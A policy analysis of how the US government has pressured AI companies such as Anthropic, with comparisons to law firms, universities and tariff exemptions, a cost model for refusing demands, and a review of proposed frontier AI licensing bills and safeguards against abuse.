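Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of Trump's ban and the designation, Business Standard reports. Companies selling shares generally have to disclose losses big enough to matter to investors, so the word "may" suggests that Anthropic hadn't identified a loss of that size by October, seven months after forecasting one. However, it would have had trouble counting potential customers who never contacted it.

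The same report gives no figure for the June shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but the cost can be roughly estimated. Anthropic took in about $127 million a day in the second quarter, or $2.3 billion over the 18 days that the export order lasted. Most of that money kept coming in, because the older models stayed available and Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If Fable 5 would have raised total sales by a tenth, the shutdown cost around $230 million. The real figure could be several times higher or lower, but losing one new product for 18 days is unlikely to have cost billions. The shutdown probably did more harm by showing customers that a model they depended on could disappear in an afternoon.

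### What rivals gained

Even if one rival had taken over all of Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract, it would have gained less than Anthropic now earns in a day. Rivals' later agreements for classified work may be worth more, especially if the military starts spending much more on AI, but the companies haven't disclosed the amounts.

Investors don't seem to have rewarded compliance much. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in late March, a month after it accepted the Pentagon's terms, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Files to Go Public* (2026). Anthropic's valuation passed OpenAI's two months later. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised more in November. Anthropic's success had more to do with selling AI to businesses than with its refusal, so these comparisons show only that refusing didn't stop investors from backing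 the company.

OpenAI also lost users for accepting. The app-tracking company Sensor Tower estimated that the number of Americans deleting ChatGPT roughly quadrupled on the day after the Pentagon deal. Claude rose to the top of Apple's download chart. This reaction took place over one weekend, and ChatGPT remained far more popular than Claude.

### Which companies are most exposed

Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Warns Government Attitudes May Hurt Customer Ties, IPO Prospectus Shows* (2026). But federal sales are a poor measure of a company's exposure to federal pressure, because it may need the government for other things.

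| Company | Federal sales | Data centers | Other dependence on federal decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Under 1% of revenue | $900.9 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing | Export rules; little business outside AI |
| OpenAI | Small next to consumer and business sales | Very large plans in the US and a project in the UAE that needs export licences | Export rules; little business outside AI |
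| Google | Small next to its other sales, but includes a share of the Pentagon's cloud contract | Builds and owns many of its own | Two antitrust cases and frequent acquisitions |
| Meta | Very small | Builds and owns many of its own | The FTC's appeal over Instagram and WhatsApp |
| xAI, owned by SpaceX | Large, mostly from SpaceX's rockets and satellites | Has large sites in and around Memphis | Licences for launches and satellites |

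xAI would probably find it hardest to refuse. SpaceX told investors that good relationships with federal agencies were critical to its business, as Deccan Chronicle reports. An official who was angry with xAI could threaten a rocket contract worth far more than anything the Pentagon pays for a chatbot.

But the government also depends on SpaceX. When Trump and Musk fell out in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. The Wall Street Journal reported the next month that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and decided that most were too important to the Pentagon and NASA to cut. The military replaced most of its use of Claude within about six months, but no other company could have taken over all of SpaceX's launches that quickly.

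Anthropic is indirectly exposed too, because it rents computing from SpaceX, which has much more to lose from an argument with Washington.

### The law firms

In early 2025 Trump issued executive orders against several large law firms whose clients or lawyers he disliked. He suspended the lawyers' security clearances, restricted their access to federal buildings and told agencies to review contracts with companies that used the firms. Like Hegseth's order to military contractors, the contract reviews gave clients a reason to leave. Perkins Coie told a court that its 15 largest clients, which provided about a quarter of its revenue, all had or competed for government contracts.

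Paul Weiss settled by promising $40 million of free legal work for causes that both sides supported, and Trump withdrew his order against the firm on 20 March, six days after issuing it. Eight more firms then made deals without waiting for an order, which brought the total promised to $940 million. Brad Karp, the chairman of Paul Weiss, told colleagues that the order could easily have destroyed the firm. He had hoped that other firms would support Paul Weiss, but some tried to recruit its clients and lawyers.

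Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey sued, and by the end of June 2025 four judges had permanently blocked the orders against all four firms. The government appealed, but the firms stayed in business. Their victories also helped the next target, Anthropic, which cited Jenner & Block's win in its brief to the Washington appeals court. WilmerHale represented Anthropic in that case.

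The firms that settled kept working too, but some of their lawyers and clients objected. Several leading litigators left Paul Weiss. The Wall Street Journal reported that lawyers at 11 large companies were moving, or planned to move, work away from firms that had settled. Trump said he might have the firms help with trade talks and coal leases, work well beyond the causes named in the announced deals.

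These cases favour refusal more clearly than Anthropic's does, but they may not be a good guide for AI companies. A law firm doesn't need export licences or a billion-dollar building, so a president has fewer ways to hurt it after losing in court. Judges also know law firms well and may defer to officials less about them than about military technology.

### The universities

Harvard depended on Washington much more than Anthropic does. Federal research money supplied about 11% of Harvard's revenue. In April 2025 the university rejected government demands for changes to its governance, hiring and admissions, and officials froze $2.2 billion in grants within hours. They later tried to stop Harvard from enrolling foreign students, but a judge blocked the attempt within a day.

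Judge Allison Burroughs ruled in September that the funding cuts were illegal, 142 days after the freeze began. Harvard reported a loss of $113 million for the year to June 2025, on revenue of $6.7 billion, which was manageable for a university with an endowment of about $57 billion. The government appealed the ruling, and in February 2026 Trump said he wanted $1 billion from the university.

Columbia gave in early and still had to pay. The government cancelled $400 million of its grants in March 2025 and didn't restore the money when Columbia accepted a list of demands two weeks later. In July, the university agreed to pay $200 million over three years, plus $21 million to settle complaints about the treatment of Jewish employees, and to accept an outside monitor. The government then restored most of the cancelled grants.

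Other universities got cheaper deals. Brown promised $50 million over ten years for job training in Rhode Island. Cornell agreed to pay the government $30 million and invest another $30 million in agricultural research, and Northwestern agreed to pay $75 million. All three regained access to much more than that in research funding, so settling made financial sense in the short run.

Brown's deal didn't end the federal government's demands. About two months later, officials asked it and eight other universities to sign a "compact" that set conditions on admissions, tuition and campus speech in return for favourable treatment in funding. Brown turned it down.

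### Tariff exemptions and Qwest

Harvard and the law firms knew the government was punishing them, but officials can also favour one company over another quietly, and it takes a large sample to detect this. Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, examined about 7,000 applications from publicly traded companies for exemptions from Trump's first-term tariffs on Chinese goods. Officials approved roughly one in seven. Companies that had given substantially more to Republicans were about four percentage points more likely to be approved, while those that had given substantially more to Democrats were more than three points less likely.

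Companies that donate to politicians may also hire better lawyers and write better applications, which could explain why Republican donors did well but not why Democratic donors did worse. Political favouritism therefore seems the more likely reason. An effect of three or four percentage points is large when the average chance of approval is about 15%, but no company could have detected it from its own rejection. The study covers only donations, and a public refusal might provoke a stronger reaction.

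Joseph Nacchio, the former chief executive of the telephone company Qwest, said that in February 2001 the National Security Agency asked Qwest to take part in a programme he believed was illegal. He refused, and by his account the agency then denied Qwest contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Nacchio's claim is plausible, but he made it while defending himself against charges of insider trading. Prosecutors said he had sold shares knowing that Qwest would miss its financial targets, and he wanted to show that he had expected secret government contracts to make up the shortfall. A jury convicted him in 2007. Much of the evidence was classified and the jury never heard it, so no court decided whether the agency had retaliated.

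The telephone companies that helped with warrantless surveillance after the September 2001 attacks fared better. Customers filed dozens of lawsuits against them, but Congress gave them immunity in 2008. If a company accepts a legally doubtful request, the government may later protect it from the consequences.

### Working out whether a company can afford to refuse

One way to estimate the cost of refusing is to take each power the government might use and multiply three numbers: the chance that officials use it, the monthly loss if they do, and the number of months before the company gets relief. The sum across all the powers is the expected loss.

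An imaginary AI company has $10 billion in cash, monthly sales of $2.5 billion and a monthly profit of $50 million. All the figures are invented.

| Power | Chance of use | Monthly loss | Months until relief | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies stop buying | 90% | $20 million | 24 | $432 million |
| Exclusion from contractors' Pentagon work | 50% | $100 million | 12 | $600 million |
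| Export order on its best model | 20% | $1 billion | 1 | $200 million |
| Delayed data center permits | 20% | $150 million | 10 | $300 million |
| Order that cuts off its cloud suppliers | 5% | $2 billion | 1 | $100 million |
| **Total** | | | | **$1.63 billion** |

The expected loss is almost three years of profit but only about 16% of the company's cash. On these numbers, the company can afford to refuse if it doesn't rely on each year's profit to pay its bills.

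Anthropic's experience in its two court cases suggests that a court could take either one month or nine to stop the order to cloud suppliers. If it takes nine months instead of one, the expected loss rises to $2.43 billion, which still looks affordable. But if officials do issue the order, the company loses $2 billion a month and runs out of cash in about five months, well before the court rules.

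Doubling any of the three numbers for a given power doubles its expected loss. The time until relief matters most here because it can vary the most. The monthly loss can't be much more than $2 billion when sales are only $2.5 billion, and doubling the chance of the order from 5% to 10% adds just $100 million to the expected loss. Waiting eight more months for relief adds $800 million and can bankrupt the company.

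The expected loss is therefore a poor guide to survival. A company should also check whether it could survive the worst combination of punishments for as long as a slow court case might last. Officials angry enough to use one power are more likely to use another, so such combinations are more likely than they would be if each punishment were independent. The company should also subtract from the expected loss whatever it would lose by accepting the demand, such as staff who resign or customers who leave.

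Anthropic's finances are much stronger than the imaginary company's. It had $131 billion in late October. Its November share sale added about $79 billion before fees, based on the number of shares that Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO* reports the company itself sold. The total, roughly $210 billion, could cover the lost federal contracts many times over.

Anthropic is vulnerable because it needs to grow. EconoTimes reports that $451.6 billion of its commitments fall due by the end of 2030. If sales stayed at October's rate until then, they would bring in about $338 billion, or $114 billion less than those commitments alone. Anthropic's cash would cover the gap and leave around $96 billion for four years of salaries and all other expenses. So a punishment that only stopped it from winning new customers could still force it to cut back or renegotiate with its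 suppliers.

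## Whether new AI laws would add to the president's leverage

Frontier companies win customers largely by releasing better models, so an official who could hold back a release could slow a company's growth without restricting the products it already sells. Several proposals before Congress would give officials this power. Their sponsors have a good reason, since some models may be too dangerous to release and companies racing each other may release them anyway. But officials could also use the power against a company that has refused a government demand, by claiming that its model is dangerous.

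The president has leverage over AI companies even without new AI laws. In June 2026, officials stopped Fable 5 by stretching export law, without any AI statute. Axios concluded that the government had shown it was willing to stop a frontier model, but hadn't settled who should make that decision or on what evidence. Amazon took its warning to the Treasury secretary, who had been following Mythos because large banks planned to use it.

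A new law might give the president more power over AI companies, or it might replace an improvised power with a more limited one. Much depends on whether officials could still use the old powers instead.

### How voluntary the current system is

On 2 June Trump issued an executive order that created what Mayer Brown describes as a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government on releasing frontier models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called for going further, with mandatory testing for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Qualified outside testers would test the models, and a government agency could block or withdraw any that posed an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Two days after the Axios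 report, the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models offline without any such testing.

Later that month OpenAI agreed, at the government's request, to release GPT-5.6 first to partners whose names it had shared with officials. The company called this "the strongest path to broader availability", which suggests it expected more trouble if it released the model to everyone at once.

No law required OpenAI to agree. It had just seen what happened to Anthropic, and fear of a similar order probably contributed to its decision, though nobody outside the company can say how much. It also had other reasons to cooperate, since the hacking risk was real and a company that helps design a review process can influence it.

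The pressure has since become more organised. A few days after technology leaders signed their accord with the White House, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the FTC in charge of an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The FTC was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so one of the officials asking them to cooperate also ran an agency that could sue them. The task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

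On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that the accord is "nonbinding" but gives companies until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX also set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

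Some of these companies may well want the audits. But a company that misses a nonbinding deadline has to guess how officials will respond, whereas under a statute with a fixed penalty, it would know the consequences of refusing. Many safety advocates also want binding rules, for a different reason. In a September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and more than a dozen other groups argued that voluntary commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

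### Three bills and a company's plan

Congress had three serious frontier AI bills before it in early December, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. On 30 November, Amodei published his own outline for a law.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | What officials could block | Other main features |
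|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent verification organisations | Dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent verification organisations | Any advanced model without prior approval | A full licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, draft (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Government safety standards, limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability when models harm third parties |
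| Amodei's plan | Outside testers and auditors, plus evaluators inside the companies | Models that outside assessments find too risky (from his June proposal) | Speed limits on AI that improves itself |

The MONITOR Act would give officials the most regular opportunities for leverage, because a company would need their approval for every advanced model. Officials could put pressure on a company by delaying approval, without refusing it. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company could lose its lead through an unexplained delay of three months. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. If they are right, rejecting the bill would leave licensing in place without written rules.

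The SAFE AI Act's timing is a problem because the Commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, the secretary could order models halted for the next 18 months, until September 2028, without most of the testing and standards meant to guide those orders. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's AI testing body, hold companies to limits on the growth of their models' capabilities. Unlike a general limit that treated companies alike, a limit set for each company could be an effective punishment.

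The FRONTIER Act requires the least of companies, but it isn't necessarily the hardest to abuse. If officials can block a model and there are no binding standards, a company has nothing to cite as proof that it complied.

Hashim and colleagues' comparison doesn't cover how quickly the regulator would have to decide or how a company could appeal. If Congress said nothing about appeals, the Administrative Procedure Act would normally apply, giving a blocked company more protection than export law gave Anthropic in June.

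A regulator also needs enough staff. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a requirement to pass government review before release is only as effective as CAISI's capacity allows. An overworked agency has to choose which applications to review first, and a company whose application was delayed would find it hard to prove that the delay was deliberate.

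None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The original FRONTIER Act, which Trahan introduced in July with the Republican Jay Obernolte, would have overridden new state rules on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures, according to FAI. State laws can stop a president from excusing a favoured company from every safety rule, but they can't help a company whose model federal officials have blocked.

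### Regulatory capture

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, Trump's technology adviser, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has turned regulation to its own advantage. A company as rich as Anthropic can pay for audits far more easily than a newcomer. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) also suggests that the leading companies may want rules that keep out competitors.

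Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that Sacks argued in September that companies don't need the government's permission to slow down. That is true, and Anthropic has done it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company put off training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve later ones. But a company that slows down alone gives that time to its rivals, and one that agrees with its rivals to slow down may have an antitrust problem. The administration also didn't leave Fable 5's safety to Anthropic in June, which is hard to square with Sacks's view that safety is up to developers.

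The charge of capture has some merit. Karpf (2026), who favours regulation, points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei was proposing rules for a race his company was winning. In October Anthropic was also circulating a draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, thought the bill arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they already were, and attributed this to the company's business interests. Those interests might include protection from another order like the one in June, since any rule that makes it harder to block a model also makes it harder to punish its developer.

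By late November, however, Amodei was proposing new federal controls on an industry whose leading company had lost two models to a Commerce Department order five months earlier. Seeking more controls after that order would be a risky way to capture a regulator. A company on better terms with the White House would have a better chance, and it could benefit if officials approved its models quickly and delayed a rival's. Capture by a company and punishment by a president both depend on officials having wide discretion, so limiting that discretion would help guard against both.

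### What the Constitution requires

A president probably can't create a licensing system for AI models by executive order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal risks of requiring government approval for AI models, concludes that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect Congress to authorise such important powers clearly. Without such a law, officials have a reason to ask for voluntary cooperation and rely on leverage to get it.

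A company might object that a licence for a model restricts speech in advance, which lawyers call prior restraint. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, persuaded a federal judge in California that software could be speech and that requiring an export licence for it raised First Amendment problems. The Supreme Court never decided the question, so the law remains unsettled.

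Even if models are protected as speech, Mark and Scher expect a licensing system to survive if its procedures are fair. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court said that fairness requires a censor, within a short fixed period, either to license a film or to go to court and prove that the film isn't protected. If a judge treated AI models like films, officials couldn't leave an application unanswered. If weights aren't speech, Congress would have to write those protections into the licensing law.

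The wording of a licensing law also affects a company's right to due process. Mark and Scher advise regulators to define what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. If the regulator "may" approve a safe model, the developer has very little claim to approval. If the regulator "shall" approve any model that passes certain tests, a developer whose model passes has a right that officials can't take away without a fair procedure.

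### Safeguards against punishment

Published technical criteria would make it harder to single out one company. Suppose the Commerce Department had announced before June that it would restrict any model able to write a certain kind of exploit. If Anthropic's tests were right, officials would then have had to restrict several other models too, or leave Fable 5 unrestricted. But nobody can write a test for a danger they haven't thought of, and Mark and Scher warn that ordinary rulemaking may be too slow for AI. Congress could let officials issue emergency orders outside the criteria, provided those orders soon expire.

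An independent decision-maker could stop an official from inventing a danger, but it is hard to make one independent of both the president and the companies. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would work for the government, where the president can put pressure on their superiors. The other two bills rely on outside organisations, which may be lenient with a developer that pays them. A commission with fixed terms offers less protection from the president than it used to, since Trump has fired members of both the FTC and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

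Congress could instead let the secretary block a model only after an outside assessor finds that it exceeds a published limit. In June, that rule might have made officials wait days for someone to reproduce Amazon's jailbreak while attackers were free to use it. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, suggested to Axios that assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, rather than concentrating on release. Officials would then have recent results when a warning arrived.

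A legal requirement to give written reasons before an order takes effect would delay an emergency response less than the other safeguards, because an official who knows why a model is dangerous can write a page about it in an hour. It would stop officials from announcing a punishment and finding the justification afterwards, as the Pentagon did in March. If the evidence is secret, a judge could read it privately. This safeguard is weak by itself, because a careful official can write down a respectable reason that isn't the real one.

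A fast appeal would limit the harm a bad order could do before a judge ruled. Congress could make every emergency order expire after 14 days unless a judge confirmed it, and forbid officials from issuing another on the same evidence. The imaginary company with $10 billion in cash would lose $1 billion a month if officials stopped its best model. It would lose at most about $470 million under a 14-day limit, but $9 billion, nearly all its cash, if the order lasted nine months.

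A judge with little technical knowledge and two weeks to decide might let a dangerous model return. If new evidence appeared, officials could again switch off a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but they couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. A law could therefore allow longer holds on models whose weights the developer plans to publish.

Congress could address the longest-lasting punishment by narrowing the exclusion statutes. It could define supply-chain risk as hidden or deceptive interference, as Judge Henderson did in her dissent, and say that openly stated contract terms don't count. The Pentagon could still cancel the contract of a supplier that refused its terms, but it would lose a quick way to remove that supplier's model from contractors' work. That could matter if the supplier openly threatened to withdraw service during a war, though an exception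 for such threats would cover most of that risk.

The same approach could apply to export law. If Congress passed a licensing law with all these protections but left the Commerce Department free to send another letter like the one in June, officials could use such a letter to punish a company. To prevent this, the new law would have to say that officials can stop a model's release on safety grounds only through the procedure it sets out. Officials would then have no backup if that procedure proved too slow.

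Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump could still veto a bill, and he has little reason to sign one that only limits his own officials. He may be more likely to sign one that also gives the administration a clear power to stop dangerous models, which it currently lacks.
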